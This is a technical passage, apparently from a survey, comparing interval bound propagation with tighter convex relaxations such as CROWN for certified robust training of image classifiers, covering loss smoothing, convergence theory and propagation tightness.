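| CIFAR-10, shallow | 8/255 | 29.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 16/255 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 2/255 | 44.5 | 53.8 | – | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 8/255 | 29.1 | 26.7 | – | 31.6 |
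| SVHN | 0.01 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 62.9 | 60.6 |

Among the three existing relaxations, IBP again falls behind at small radii and leads at large ones. The new method beats IBP in all twelve settings and always ranks first or second among the four methods. It is an exception to the paradox because it trains with a single relaxation that is usually tighter than IBP and still does better at large radii.

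Some gains over IBP at large radii are small (0.7 points on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 16/255). Lee and colleagues give one figure per setting, and differences this small could come from the random seed. The gain in clean accuracy can be much larger. On the deep CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the new method classifies 49.2 percent of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 40.5 percent for IBP.

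The new method differs from CROWN-IBP (R) only in the lower slopes of the final backsubstitution, so comparing the two isolates the effect of those slopes. However, the new slopes make the loss smoother and the bounds tighter, so the results can't show how much each change contributes. Lee and colleagues made their main comparison of tightness on a network trained with the new method, which probably favours that method. The new loss may still jump, since a tiny change in the weights can flip a slope between 0 and 1. If so, a relaxation doesn't have to be continuous to train better than IBP.

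Zhang and colleagues attributed the success of the hybrid CROWN-IBP scheme to the good starting point that the tight bound provides for later interval training. Lee and colleagues argue that the scheme works because the gradual change to the IBP loss makes the landscape smoother before the network becomes too specialised for small perturbations. On the deep CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the hybrid certifies 33.1 percent of images, against 26.7 percent for CROWN-IBP (R) and 31.6 percent for the new method. At 2/255, the hybrid certifies fewer images than CROWN-IBP (R), 47.7 percent against 53.8 percent. These figures fit both explanations, because both predict that ending with the IBP loss helps most at large radii. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* reduces both non-smoothness and sensitivity in another way, by averaging the loss.

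### A convergence proof for interval training

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that under strict conditions, interval training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example. They consider a two-class classifier with one hidden layer of m ReLUs. The first-layer weights start at random values, and the output weights are random signs that stay fixed. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. They assume that no allowed perturbations can make two training inputs multiples of each other. The result holds with high probability if the radius is small enough and the hidden layer is wide enough.

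The proof tracks the certified margins, which are the IBP lower bounds on how strongly the network favours the correct class. How fast these margins change depends on a matrix whose entries compare the margin gradients of each pair of training examples. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of this matrix over random starting weights. As long as the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 during training, the certified loss falls exponentially.

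The matrix changes when neurons switch between active and inactive. In a wide network each neuron's weights move only slightly, so few neurons switch. Wang and colleagues can therefore guarantee that the loss falls exponentially for a time proportional to √m. The remaining question is whether the loss becomes small within that time.

In ordinary training, their limit on the starting loss doesn't depend on the width, so a wide enough network always has enough time. With IBP, the limit contains a term proportional to ε√m, because the output interval widens as the layer does. The time needed then grows with √m as well. For n training examples with d input coordinates and a permitted failure probability p, the proof requires

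(c₁pλ₀²/(d^1.5·n³) − c₂ndε/p) · √m > c₃n/p + c₄,

where c₁ to c₄ are positive constants. If the bracket is positive, a large enough m satisfies the inequality. If it isn't, no width does. The radius must therefore be smaller than a constant times p²λ₀²/(d^2.5·n⁴), and a second condition limits it further so that few neurons switch. (The printed theorem has n³ instead of n⁴ in the limit on ε, and a plus sign in the condition on m where the proof leads to a minus.)

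For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, d^2.5·n⁴ is about 1.7 × 10²³. The theorem therefore applies only to radii far below those used in experiments.

Wang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 5, using a fixed radius throughout. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, training got stuck at an error near 50 percent, the same as random guessing. Yet interval training works on all ten digits at ε = 0.3 when the radius rises gradually. The theorem doesn't cover such a schedule. It also assumes infinitely small steps, which rules out the difficulty that sensitivity and smoothness are meant to describe, because that difficulty arises only when the slope changes within a step.

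Wang and colleagues call their analysis the first for interval training, and they mention no comparable theorem for DeepZ or CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues note that existing convergence results don't carry over directly to relaxations, which require more complex symbolic calculations than an ordinary pass through the network. Without a matching result for a tighter relaxation, we can't conclude from the theorem that interval training converges where training with tighter bounds would fail.

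## Attempts to repair the training loss of tighter relaxations

If tighter relaxations do worse than IBP because of jumps and rapid changes in their loss, removing these should let them outperform IBP. Researchers have tried changing the bounding lines, and they have also tried leaving the relaxation unchanged and averaging its loss over nearby weights.

### Changing the bounding lines

Jovanović and colleagues searched systematically for better variants of the existing relaxations. They combined candidate lower and upper lines for ReLUs that are unstable, always active or always off. They dropped combinations that don't enclose the ReLU, and any for which another candidate is tighter and no worse in continuity or sensitivity. They added variants that switch between lines, blend them gradually or take the hidden-layer bounds from IBP.

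The next table shows the effect of holding CROWN's lower line fixed. Here v is the input of the ReLU, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds on v.

| Relaxation | Lower line, unstable | Lower line, always active | Lower line, always off | Where the bounds can jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0 or v | v | 0 | \|l\| = u |
| CROWN-0 | 0 | v | 0 | l = 0 |
| CROWN-1 | v | v | 0 | u = 0 |
| CROWN-0-C | 0 | l | 0 | nowhere |
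| CROWN-1-C | v | v | v | nowhere |

The earlier small network with one adjustable weight w shows why fixing the lower line doesn't remove the jumps in the bounds. Its output y₁ is 1 plus a hidden unit, ReLU(x + w), and y₂ is the difference between two such units. CROWN's lower bound on y₁ jumps at w = 0, where the lower line switches. CROWN-1 has no jump there, but its bound jumps between −1 and 1 at w = −1, where the units switch off. That jump is twice the height of CROWN's. CROWN-0 is exact for y₁ when the units are unstable, but its bound on y₂ jumps from −2 to 0 at w = 1, as the hBox bound does.

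The two continuous versions avoid these jumps by being loose on both sides. CROWN-0-C replaces the exact relation for active units with the constant l, so its bound on y₂ stays at −2 from w = 1, the same as IBP's. CROWN-1-C keeps the line v even for inactive units. At w = −5, its lower bound on y₁ is only −5, although y₁ is always 1. In measurements by Jovanović and colleagues, CROWN-0-C stays tighter than IBP, but CROWN-1-C becomes extremely loose.

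Lowering the sensitivity also loosens the bounds. Their high degree comes from the slope u/(u − l) of the upper line, so some variants replace this line with v − l or the constant u. Making these variants continuous as well removes most of their remaining tightness. The worst was a continuous variant of hBox, which had an area under the certification curve of 0.00 on a normally trained MNIST network, compared with 0.73 for IBP.

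Jovanović and colleagues trained the dense and convolutional MNIST networks with the modified relaxations, and none of these relaxations beat IBP. CROWN-1 and CROWN-1-C did worse than CROWN, while some similar changes to other relaxations improved results.

Most of these variants change two or three properties at once, so their results don't isolate the effect of each one. CROWN-Soft comes closest to testing continuity alone, because it blends the two lower lines gradually instead of switching between them. It still doesn't beat IBP, so removing the jumps from CROWN is not enough. However, CROWN-Soft leaves the upper line unchanged, so the high sensitivity remains.

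The search also covered only rules that choose a neuron's lines from that neuron's own bounds. Lee and colleagues' relaxation, which chooses the slopes for their effect on the final loss, beat IBP in all twelve of their settings. So a relaxation can be tighter than IBP and also train better, even though this search didn't find one that does.

### Adding jumps to interval bounds

Jovanović and colleagues also approached the trade-off from the other side, by making IBP worse in controlled ways. As described earlier, the continuous version widens [l, u] to [l − ω, u + ω] before every ReLU layer. A second version adds a varying amount of slack:

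[ l − ω(⌈Fl⌉ − Fl), u + ω(Fu − ⌊Fu⌋) ],

where ⌈ ⌉ and ⌊ ⌋ round up and down to a whole number. The slack on each side varies between 0 and ω, and it jumps by ω whenever Fl or Fu passes a whole number. A larger F therefore gives more jumps, while the average slack stays roughly the same. For a given ω, this version is always tighter than the continuous one.

The table gives the mean certified accuracy in percent over four seeds, for the MNIST convolutional network at ε = 0.3.

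| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 1.5 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 45.4 |
| F = 1 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| F = 10 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 80.8 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 32.7 |
| F = 100 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 76.7 | 68.0 | 20.1 |
| F = 300 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 24.9 | 11.3 |
| F = 1000 | 86.1 | 81.9 | 57.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

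At ω = 1, the continuous version certifies 80.0 percent. The tighter version with few jumps certifies 81.8 percent, so here the extra tightness helps more than the jumps hurt. With F = 1000, the result drops to 57.0 percent and the standard deviation rises from about half a point to 12.9, because some runs fail.

When each jump is only 0.01 high (ω = 0.01), even F = 1000 does no measurable harm, although the number of jumps is the same function of l and u as before. The harm to training evidently depends on the height of the jumps as well as their number, so counting them, as Jovanović and colleagues did during training, is a poor way to estimate it.

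We can also compare versions that are about equally tight. If the bounds are spread evenly between jumps, the average slack in the jumping version is ω/2, so its results at ω = 1 should be compared with the continuous result at ω = 0.5. The continuous version reaches 82.0 percent, against 81.8 percent for the jumping version with F = 1 and 57.0 percent with F = 1000. The continuous version also does better for every F in the same comparison at ω = 2 and ω = 3. On this rough matching, jumps never help, and the benefit at F = 1 comes entirely from the smaller slack.

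However, adding more jumps also steepens the slope between them, where the lower bound in the formula changes 1 + ωF times as fast as l. With ω = 1 and F = 1000, every ReLU layer multiplies the gradient by 1,001, compared with 2 for F = 1. The collapse at large F could come from these larger gradients as much as from the jumps. Adding a function that is flat between jumps would have separated the two effects.

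### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

Gaussian loss smoothing keeps the relaxation and changes the objective. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* replaces the certified loss L(θ) at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + ξ)],

where each entry of ξ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

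The CROWN bound on y₁, again treated as a loss to minimise, shows how this works. It equals w for w > 0 and 1 otherwise, so it has a cliff of height 1 at zero. The slope of the smoothed loss is

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) is the probability of a value below t. The first term is the average of the ordinary slopes. The second is the effect of the cliff, and it grows as w approaches zero. Ordinary gradient descent from w = 0.25 went over the cliff. On the smoothed loss with σ = 0.1 and the same step size, the first step leads to 0.17, and w settles there.

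The minimum of the smoothed loss is slightly off, because the original loss is even lower just above zero. With σ = 1, the smoothed minimum moves to w = −0.3, on the wrong side of the cliff. Too much smoothing can therefore give a worse result than no smoothing.

Averaging also flattens narrow ripples. A sine wave with a period of 2σ shrinks to less than 1 percent of its height, while one with a period of 20σ keeps 95 percent. Narrow local minima therefore disappear before wide ones as σ grows.

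*Gaussian Loss Smoothing* states these effects more generally in a theorem. If the loss doesn't grow too fast as the weights grow, the smoothed loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order. If the weights are also bounded, the smoothed loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. The theorem also states that smoothing makes local optima shallower, but the proof covers only a single weight and leaves out everything outside the neighbourhood of the optimum. Leaving this out is justified only for small σ.

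Smoothing makes local optima shallower, but it does not lower sensitivity in the original sense of polynomial degree, because averaging a polynomial over normal noise gives a polynomial of the same degree. A high degree was supposed to indicate deep local optima.

To see how much smoothing a real network needs, the researchers plotted the loss of a small PGD-trained network along the gradient of the CROWN loss. A spurious local minimum remained at σ = 0.000001 but disappeared at σ = 0.00005, and at σ = 0.0005 the loss was almost flat. Yet the training runs started at σ = 0.001, and values between 0.001 and 0.01 worked best in a 50-epoch test, so a plot along one direction is evidently a poor guide to choosing σ for training.

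### Estimating the smoothed gradient

Nobody can compute the average over all weight changes exactly, so training relies on samples. The first method in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* is PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), an algorithm from 2010 that uses only values of the loss and never its gradient. One update works as follows:

1. Draw 128 random weight changes ξᵢ.
2. Compute the certified loss at θ + ξᵢ and at θ − ξᵢ, which gives a pair of values rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻.
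3. Estimate the gradient for the weights as a multiple of Σ ξᵢ(rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻). Directions in which the loss changes a lot count for more.
4. Estimate a gradient for σ too, by checking whether large weight changes gave a higher average loss than small ones. If they did, σ shrinks.
5. Update θ and σ, and repeat.

Because PGPE compares loss values, its gradient estimate reflects jumps in the loss. In the example, if w = 0.05 and ξ = 0.1, the loss is 0.15 at w + ξ = 0.15 and 1 at w − ξ = −0.05, so the estimate moves w away from the jump.

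Training takes a lot of compute because 128 pairs cover only 128 directions. The smallest of the main networks has about 5,200 weights on MNIST, so each update leaves out more than 97 percent of the dimensions. More samples help, but in one test, increasing the number of loss evaluations from 256 to 1,024 raised certified accuracy by only 0.3 points and brought the compute to almost 1,200 GPU-hours.

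The second method, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), computes ordinary gradients at a few perturbed copies of the weights and averages them. Two copies are enough in practice, so RGS only doubles the computation needed for training. On a five-layer network, it is up to 40 times as fast as PGPE.

However, RGS doesn't follow the smoothed loss when the original loss jumps. In the example, it recovers only the first term, Φ(w/σ), which is always positive, so it pushes w over the cliff just as ordinary gradient descent does. An appendix to the paper acknowledges this limitation. RGS can average out rapid changes in slope, but not jumps. If RGS helps as much as PGPE does, the jumps can't have been the main obstacle.

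### Results on small networks

The first experiments used CNN3, a network with two small convolutional layers and an output layer. A complete branch-and-bound verifier computed the certified accuracy of every network, so a loose training relaxation was no disadvantage at test time. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset, ε | Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE |
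|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 91.23 (96.02) | 87.02 (94.52) |
| | hBox | 88.18 (94.79) | 90.57 (96.12) |
| | CROWN-IBP (R) | 88.76 (94.33) | 90.23 (96.69) |
| | CROWN | 90.04 (95.95) | 91.53 (97.44) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 77.23 (91.02) | 74.00 (89.16) |
| | hBox | 57.86 (83.75) | 70.52 (86.58) |
| | CROWN-IBP (R) | 70.55 (86.97) | 71.95 (90.57) |
| | CROWN | 66.69 (85.70) | 74.28 (91.05) |
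| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 37.69 (48.05) | 34.09 (44.55) |
| | CROWN-IBP (R) | 35.75 (44.49) | 37.51 (51.19) |
| | CROWN | 36.72 (47.70) | 38.95 (54.17) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 25.72 (34.63) | 21.75 (30.48) |
| | CROWN-IBP (R) | 22.66 (31.60) | 21.40 (32.36) |
| | CROWN | 22.97 (33.06) | 22.19 (31.37) |

IBP has the highest certified accuracy in all four settings when networks are trained with ordinary gradients, but CROWN has the highest when they are trained with PGPE. This reversal is the strongest evidence so far that CROWN falls behind because of optimization rather than some property of the bounds themselves.

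But part of it comes from IBP getting worse. Its certified accuracy falls by 3.2 to 4.2 points with PGPE, and smoothing may not be the reason. To save time, the PGPE runs started from PGD-trained weights, and at the two smaller radii they used the full radius from the beginning. Tightness measurements by Jovanović and colleagues show that IBP bounds are extremely loose on PGD-trained networks, so these weights are a bad starting point for interval training and a much better one for CROWN. The two columns also differ in training length and learning rate.

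A fairer comparison is between CROWN with PGPE and interval training done in the usual way. CROWN with PGPE does better at the smaller radii, by 0.3 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 6.1 points higher. It does worse at the larger radii, by 3.0 points on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. Smoothing thus lets CROWN overtake IBP only at small radii, where IBP had little or no advantage in most earlier experiments.

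The RGS runs give a cleaner comparison because they used the same starting weights, schedule and settings as the ordinary runs. The next table covers the small-radius cases in which CROWN was trained with all three methods, with clean accuracy in brackets. The smallest network, CNN3-tiny, has 1,100 weights.

| Dataset, ε, network | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, RGS | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
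| MNIST, 0.1, CNN3-tiny | 82.46 (89.76) | 68.47 (89.24) | 82.66 (91.33) | 85.00 (91.94) |
| MNIST, 0.1, CNN3 | 91.23 (96.02) | 90.04 (95.95) | 91.88 (97.37) | 91.53 (97.44) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN3 | 37.69 (48.05) | 36.72 (47.70) | 41.14 (54.93) | 38.95 (54.17) |

Unlike PGPE, RGS can't detect jumps, yet it recovers 14.2 of the 16.5 points that PGPE gains on CNN3-tiny and does better than PGPE on CNN3. This suggests that rapid changes in slope do more harm than jumps, at least in these settings. The evidence isn't conclusive, because PGPE's poor coverage of the weight space could hide the benefit of removing jumps. PGPE does better than RGS on CNN3-tiny, where poor coverage matters least.

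On CNN3 at ε = 0.1, RGS raises the certified accuracy of CROWN by 1.8 points and that of CROWN-IBP (R) by 2.0, but lowers that of IBP by 0.8. This suggests that the gains don't come from an effect of weight noise unrelated to the relaxation, such as preventing overfitting, because such an effect should help interval training too.

All these results appear to come from single runs, and some of the differences are small. When De Palma repeated his CIFAR-10 experiments six times on a larger network, the 95 percent confidence intervals for mean certified accuracy were still ±0.24 to ±0.50 points. The 0.3-point lead of CROWN with PGPE over ordinary interval training on MNIST could easily be noise.

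PGPE also works with relaxations that have no usable gradient. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* reports training CNN3-tiny with α-CROWN, which adjusts the lower slopes of CROWN for each input to tighten the final bound. Certified accuracy rose from 85.00 to 85.15 percent, a gain of 15 of the 10,000 test images. With only one adjustment step, every slope ended at 0 or 1, much as in the method of Lee and colleagues, who trained with ordinary gradients.

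### Larger networks and cost

RGS made it possible to train CNN5, which has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and a wider version called CNN5-L. The experiments also include MTL-IBP for comparison. It is one of the newer methods that mix IBP bounds with attacks, and its loss is a weighted average of the loss on an attacked input and the IBP loss. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

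| Dataset, ε, network | IBP | CROWN | MTL-IBP | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, CNN5 | 95.82 (97.94) | 95.95 (98.50) | 96.25 (98.74) | 97.15 (98.97) |
| MNIST, 0.1, CNN5-L | – | – | 97.17 (98.91) | 97.61 (99.21) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN5 | 45.36 (54.92) | 53.16 (65.43) | 53.81 (67.03) | 54.91 (67.88) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN5-L | – | – | 56.36 (70.60) | 59.34 (72.64) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN5 | 13.92 (19.55) | – | 18.07 (26.92) | 19.73 (27.84) |

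CROWN with RGS has the highest certified and clean accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-10 with CNN5, it certifies 9.6 points more than IBP. But CROWN trained with ordinary gradients is already 7.8 points ahead of IBP there, so smoothing adds only 1.8 points. The paradox therefore does not appear in this setting, probably in part because the complete verifier can certify networks on which the training bounds are still loose.

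CROWN accounts for most of the computation. Training CNN5 on MNIST with CROWN and RGS takes about one GPU-hour per epoch, or roughly 70 in total. Interval training of the same network takes ten minutes on one GPU of the same type. PGPE would need an estimated 40 GPU-hours per epoch.

Smoothed training needed too much compute to be used on CNN7, the seven-layer network that the best current methods use. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a CNN5-L with 1.25 million weights trained with CROWN and RGS certifies 59.3 percent of the images, compared with 56.0 percent for an interval-trained CNN7 with 17.2 million weights and 63.2 percent for a CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP. On MNIST at 0.1, even a CNN7 trained with plain interval bounds certifies more images than the smoothed CNN5-L, 98.3 percent against 97.6 percent.

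Smoothing hasn't changed common practice since *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* was published in a journal in 2025. In 2026, De Palma still described IBP as the usual choice for computing bounds during training, and cited smoothing only as an attempt to overcome the optimization problems of tighter relaxations. His method combines IBP bounds with attacks and trains the network to imitate the internal features of a PGD-trained one. It reaches 64.4 percent certified and 81.6 percent clean accuracy with a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. These figures don't show which bounds would train better under equal conditions, because the architectures differ.

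### Large radii

Smoothing helps least in the settings where IBP's advantage is greatest. With CNN5 on MNIST at ε = 0.3, CROWN with RGS certifies 87.0 percent of the images, compared with 87.7 percent for IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it certifies 25.3 percent, compared with 29.1 percent for IBP, although its clean accuracy is only one point lower.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing* also reports runs that started from the interval-trained weights and continued with CROWN and RGS. On MNIST, this raised clean accuracy from 95.0 to 95.5 percent and certified accuracy from 87.7 to 88.7 percent, level with MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by only 0.1 points and clean accuracy by 0.6. No control run continued with IBP from the same weights, so the gains could come from longer training.

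Changing the initial weights makes a much larger difference than these gains. On CIFAR-10, CROWN with RGS certifies 4.0 points more from interval-trained weights than from the usual initialization. One possible explanation is that gradient descent still can't find these weights by itself, even with smoothing. The paper gives another: a large radius makes many more ReLUs unstable, so a network can be certified only if training constrains it more strongly than CROWN does. A stronger penalty on the size of the weights doesn't seem to be a substitute for this constraint, because MTL-IBP was already tuned with one. If the paper's explanation is right, IBP's looseness helps at large radii because it constrains the network more, and making CROWN's loss easier to optimize would not have the same effect.

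## Propagation tightness and when interval bounds are exact

Loose bounds constrain a network only if they influence training, which they might do by pushing the weights towards values that make the bounds tight. Mao and colleagues measure this tightness by comparing the box that IBP computes with the smallest box that contains every true output. Most of their theory concerns deep linear networks, which stack linear layers without ReLUs. Such a network can compute only a linear function, but IBP still loses precision on it, and both boxes have simple formulas.

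They presented the work at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and revised several theorems and proofs in 2026. The revised paper reports a formalisation of its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

### The two boxes and their ratio

A deep linear network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L computes f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. Let ε be the vector of input radii, which are all equal in the usual case. The layer-wise box is the set of output intervals that IBP computes, and the optimal box is the smallest set of intervals that contains every true output. Both have their centre at f(x), and their radii are

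optimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε,

layer-wise radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε.

The two formulas differ only in when they take absolute values. The first takes them after multiplying the matrices, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel. It gives the exact range because the product is a single linear layer, for which IBP is exact. The second takes them at every layer, as IBP does, which prevents any cancellation.

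The propagation tightness τ of each output is its optimal radius divided by its layer-wise radius. It is never above 1. A network is propagation invariant if the optimal and layer-wise boxes coincide for every input box.

For example, suppose both weight matrices of a two-layer network have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). For inputs a and b, the hidden units compute a + b and a − b, and the outputs are their sum, 2a, and their difference, 2b. With input radius 1, each output has a true radius of 2. The layer-wise calculation uses the absolute value of each weight, which is always 1 here, so each hidden unit has radius 2 and each output has radius 4. Thus τ = 2/4 = 0.5 for both outputs.

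The optimal box is enough for exact certification if the outputs are logit differences. The upper end of each optimal interval is then the true maximum of zᵢ − zₜ, which has to be below zero for the network to be robust. The box ignores dependencies between the differences, but this doesn't affect certification because we check each difference separately.

IBP can bound each logit exactly and still give loose bounds on the difference between logits. Suppose a network has one input x with perturbation radius ε, two hidden units that both equal x, and the logits 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 2h₂. All its weights are positive, so IBP is exact for both logits. The difference between the logits, h₂ − h₁, is always zero, but IBP gives it a radius of 2ε, even with the subtraction merged into the last layer.

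### Tightness and box width

A small box doesn't imply a high τ. If we multiply the first weight matrix in the example by 10, the radii grow from 2 and 4 to 20 and 40, but τ stays at 0.5. A network with large positive weights can have very wide boxes and still have τ = 1, because its outputs actually reach the bounds.

The literature has used "tightness" in both senses. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues used it for the width of the IBP box, and designed a weight initialisation that keeps this width roughly constant from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues found that in networks initialised this way, τ fell exponentially with depth while the inverse of the IBP loss rose slightly, so someone judging by the loss alone would see a small improvement. τ also differs from relaxation tightness, which compares how much different relaxations can certify on one network.

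Training can reduce box width without raising τ. For example, suppose a network with one input, two hidden units and one output has first-layer weights 2 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. The hidden units contribute 2 and −1 to the output, so the true radius is ε, the layer-wise radius is 3ε and τ = 0.333. A gradient step of size 0.1 to reduce the layer-wise radius changes the first-layer weights to 1.9 and −0.9 and the output weights to 0.8 and 0.9, which makes the contributions 1.52 and −0.81. The layer-wise radius falls to 2.33ε, but the true radius falls by a larger proportion, to 0.71ε, so τ falls to 0.305.

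### The sign condition

In a two-layer linear network, each input reaches each output through every hidden unit. Let pₖⱼ be the weight from input j to hidden unit k, and qᵢₖ the weight from hidden unit k to output i. The path through unit k contributes qᵢₖpₖⱼ. The optimal radius uses the absolute value of the sum of these contributions, and the layer-wise radius uses the sum of their absolute values. These are equal only if no contributions cancel, so the network is propagation invariant if and only if, for every input j and output i, the products qᵢₖpₖⱼ are all nonnegative or all nonpositive across hidden units.

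In the example with τ = 0.5, input b reaches the first output through two hidden units, with weight +1 through one and −1 through the other. The two contributions cancel, so b has no effect on that output, but IBP counts both.

Networks without negative weights always meet the condition, and some networks with negative weights do too. If the first matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2, −3), and the second has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −2), the two paths from each input to each output have the same sign. Both formulas then give output radii of 7 and 12.

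The condition becomes very restrictive when all the weights are nonzero. For any two inputs and any two outputs, the four corresponding entries of the product matrix W₂W₁ must have a positive product. To prove this, Mao and colleagues multiply the contributions of the four paths through a single hidden unit k. Each of the four weights involved appears twice, so the result is a positive square. Under the sign condition, each path's contribution has the same sign as its entry in W₂W₁, so the product of the four entries is positive too.

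Three of the signs in any such block therefore determine the fourth. Choosing the signs in one row and one column of a d × d matrix fixes all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. For d = 10, that is 19 of 100, and only about one in 2.4 × 10²⁴ sign patterns is possible.

For an image classifier, this means that the weights for any two classes must have the same sign at every pixel or opposite signs at every pixel. If brightening one pixel raises the score for a 3 and lowers the score for an 8, then brightening any other pixel must also move the two scores in opposite directions. Among any three classes, at least two must have identical sign patterns. With 784 pixels and ten classes, we could freely choose only 793 of the 7,840 signs.

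Mao and colleagues call this an "extreme regularization" and use it to explain why networks that IBP can certify lose clean accuracy. The condition gets stricter with more layers, because all paths from an input to an output must agree in sign, and the number of these paths is the product of the hidden-layer widths.

### Zero weights and nearly exact boxes

The restriction disappears if the weights can be zero. Let the second layer be the identity matrix, which passes each hidden unit to its own output. Then

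|I · W₁| = |W₁| = |I| · |W₁|,

so IBP is exact for any first layer. Take the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) for W₁. Three entries of the product are positive and one is negative, a pattern that dense weights can't produce with exact boxes. Only one path connects each input to each output here, so there is nothing for it to disagree with.

Mao and colleagues' 2024 theorem requires certain rows and columns of the weight matrices to be "all non-zero". If this means only that each has at least one nonzero entry, the identity matrix is a counterexample. An appendix to the revised paper rules out this case by requiring every entry to be nonzero.

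A network can therefore compute any linear function with exact boxes, as long as its hidden layers have at least as many neurons as there are outputs, but the sign condition limits how densely it can mix its hidden units. Real networks also have many missing paths, because a convolutional layer connects each neuron to only a small patch of the previous layer, and a ReLU that is off removes every path through it.

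A network that fails the condition can still have a τ very close to 1. If we keep the same first layer and replace the zeros in the identity matrix with 0.1, the second layer has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). All the weights are nonzero, and the product still has three positive entries and one negative one, so the boxes can't be exact. But the optimal radius is 2 and the layer-wise radius is 2.2, so τ is 0.91. The count of 2d − 1 free signs applies only at τ = 1, so it doesn't measure how much freedom a network loses at τ = 0.9 or 0.98.

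### Random initial weights

Before training, interval bounds for a wide network are far from exact. Mao and colleagues calculate τ for a two-layer linear network whose weights are drawn independently from zero-mean normal distributions. Here they define τ as the average optimal radius divided by the average layer-wise radius, which is simpler than averaging the ratio itself.

Let the hidden layer have n units, and scale the weights to have standard deviation 1. For each pair of input and output, the layer-wise radius adds up n terms |q||p|. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so each term averages 2/π and the sum averages 2n/π. The optimal radius uses |Σqₖpₖ| instead. These terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the average of this sum grows only as √(2n/π) for large n. The exact ratio is

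τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. At n = 500, τ is about 0.056, so on average the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as it needs to be.

Each additional layer loosens the interval bounds further. Mao and colleagues prove that τ in a network with L layers is at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋, where n is the width of the narrowest hidden layer and ⌊L/2⌋ is half of L, rounded down. Their proof pairs up the layers and counts one loss of precision per pair.

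For normally distributed weights, we can compute the ratio exactly instead of bounding it. Multiplying a fixed vector by a random matrix of this kind gives a vector of independent normal entries, so we can repeat the calculation for one hidden layer at the next. The ratio is the product of τ(n) over all L − 1 hidden layers.

| Width of each hidden layer | τ, two layers | Bound on τ, four layers | τ, four layers |
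|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.617 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.149 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

The standard deviation of the weights cancels in all these ratios, so rescaling the initial weights, as Shi and colleagues do to keep box width steady, can't raise τ.

### ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, τ depends on the input, and computing the optimal box is intractable for all but small networks. Mao and colleagues therefore use an approximation, called local tightness, for very small boxes. Unless some hidden unit's input is exactly zero, no ReLU changes state within a small enough box around x. Each ReLU layer then acts as a diagonal matrix Dₖ with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one, and the network is linear inside the box. Local tightness is

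τ(x) = |W_L D_(L−1) ⋯ D₁W₁| **1** / ( |W_L| D_(L−1) ⋯ D₁|W₁| **1** ),

where **1** is a vector of ones and the division is separate for each output. Both boxes shrink to a point as ε goes to zero, so this is a ratio of growth rates. It shows how fast the optimal box starts to widen compared with the layer-wise one.

In the earlier network y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), τ varies with the input. At (0.5, 0), both units are active and y = 2a. The optimal radius grows at a rate of 2 and the layer-wise radius at a rate of 4, so τ = 0.5. At (0, 0.5), only the first unit is active, so y = a + b and τ = 1. For a larger box, the local τ only approximates the actual ratio. With ε = 0.5 around (0, 0.5), both units become unstable. The true range is [0, 1.5] and IBP gives [0, 2], so the actual ratio is 0.75, compared with the local value of 1.

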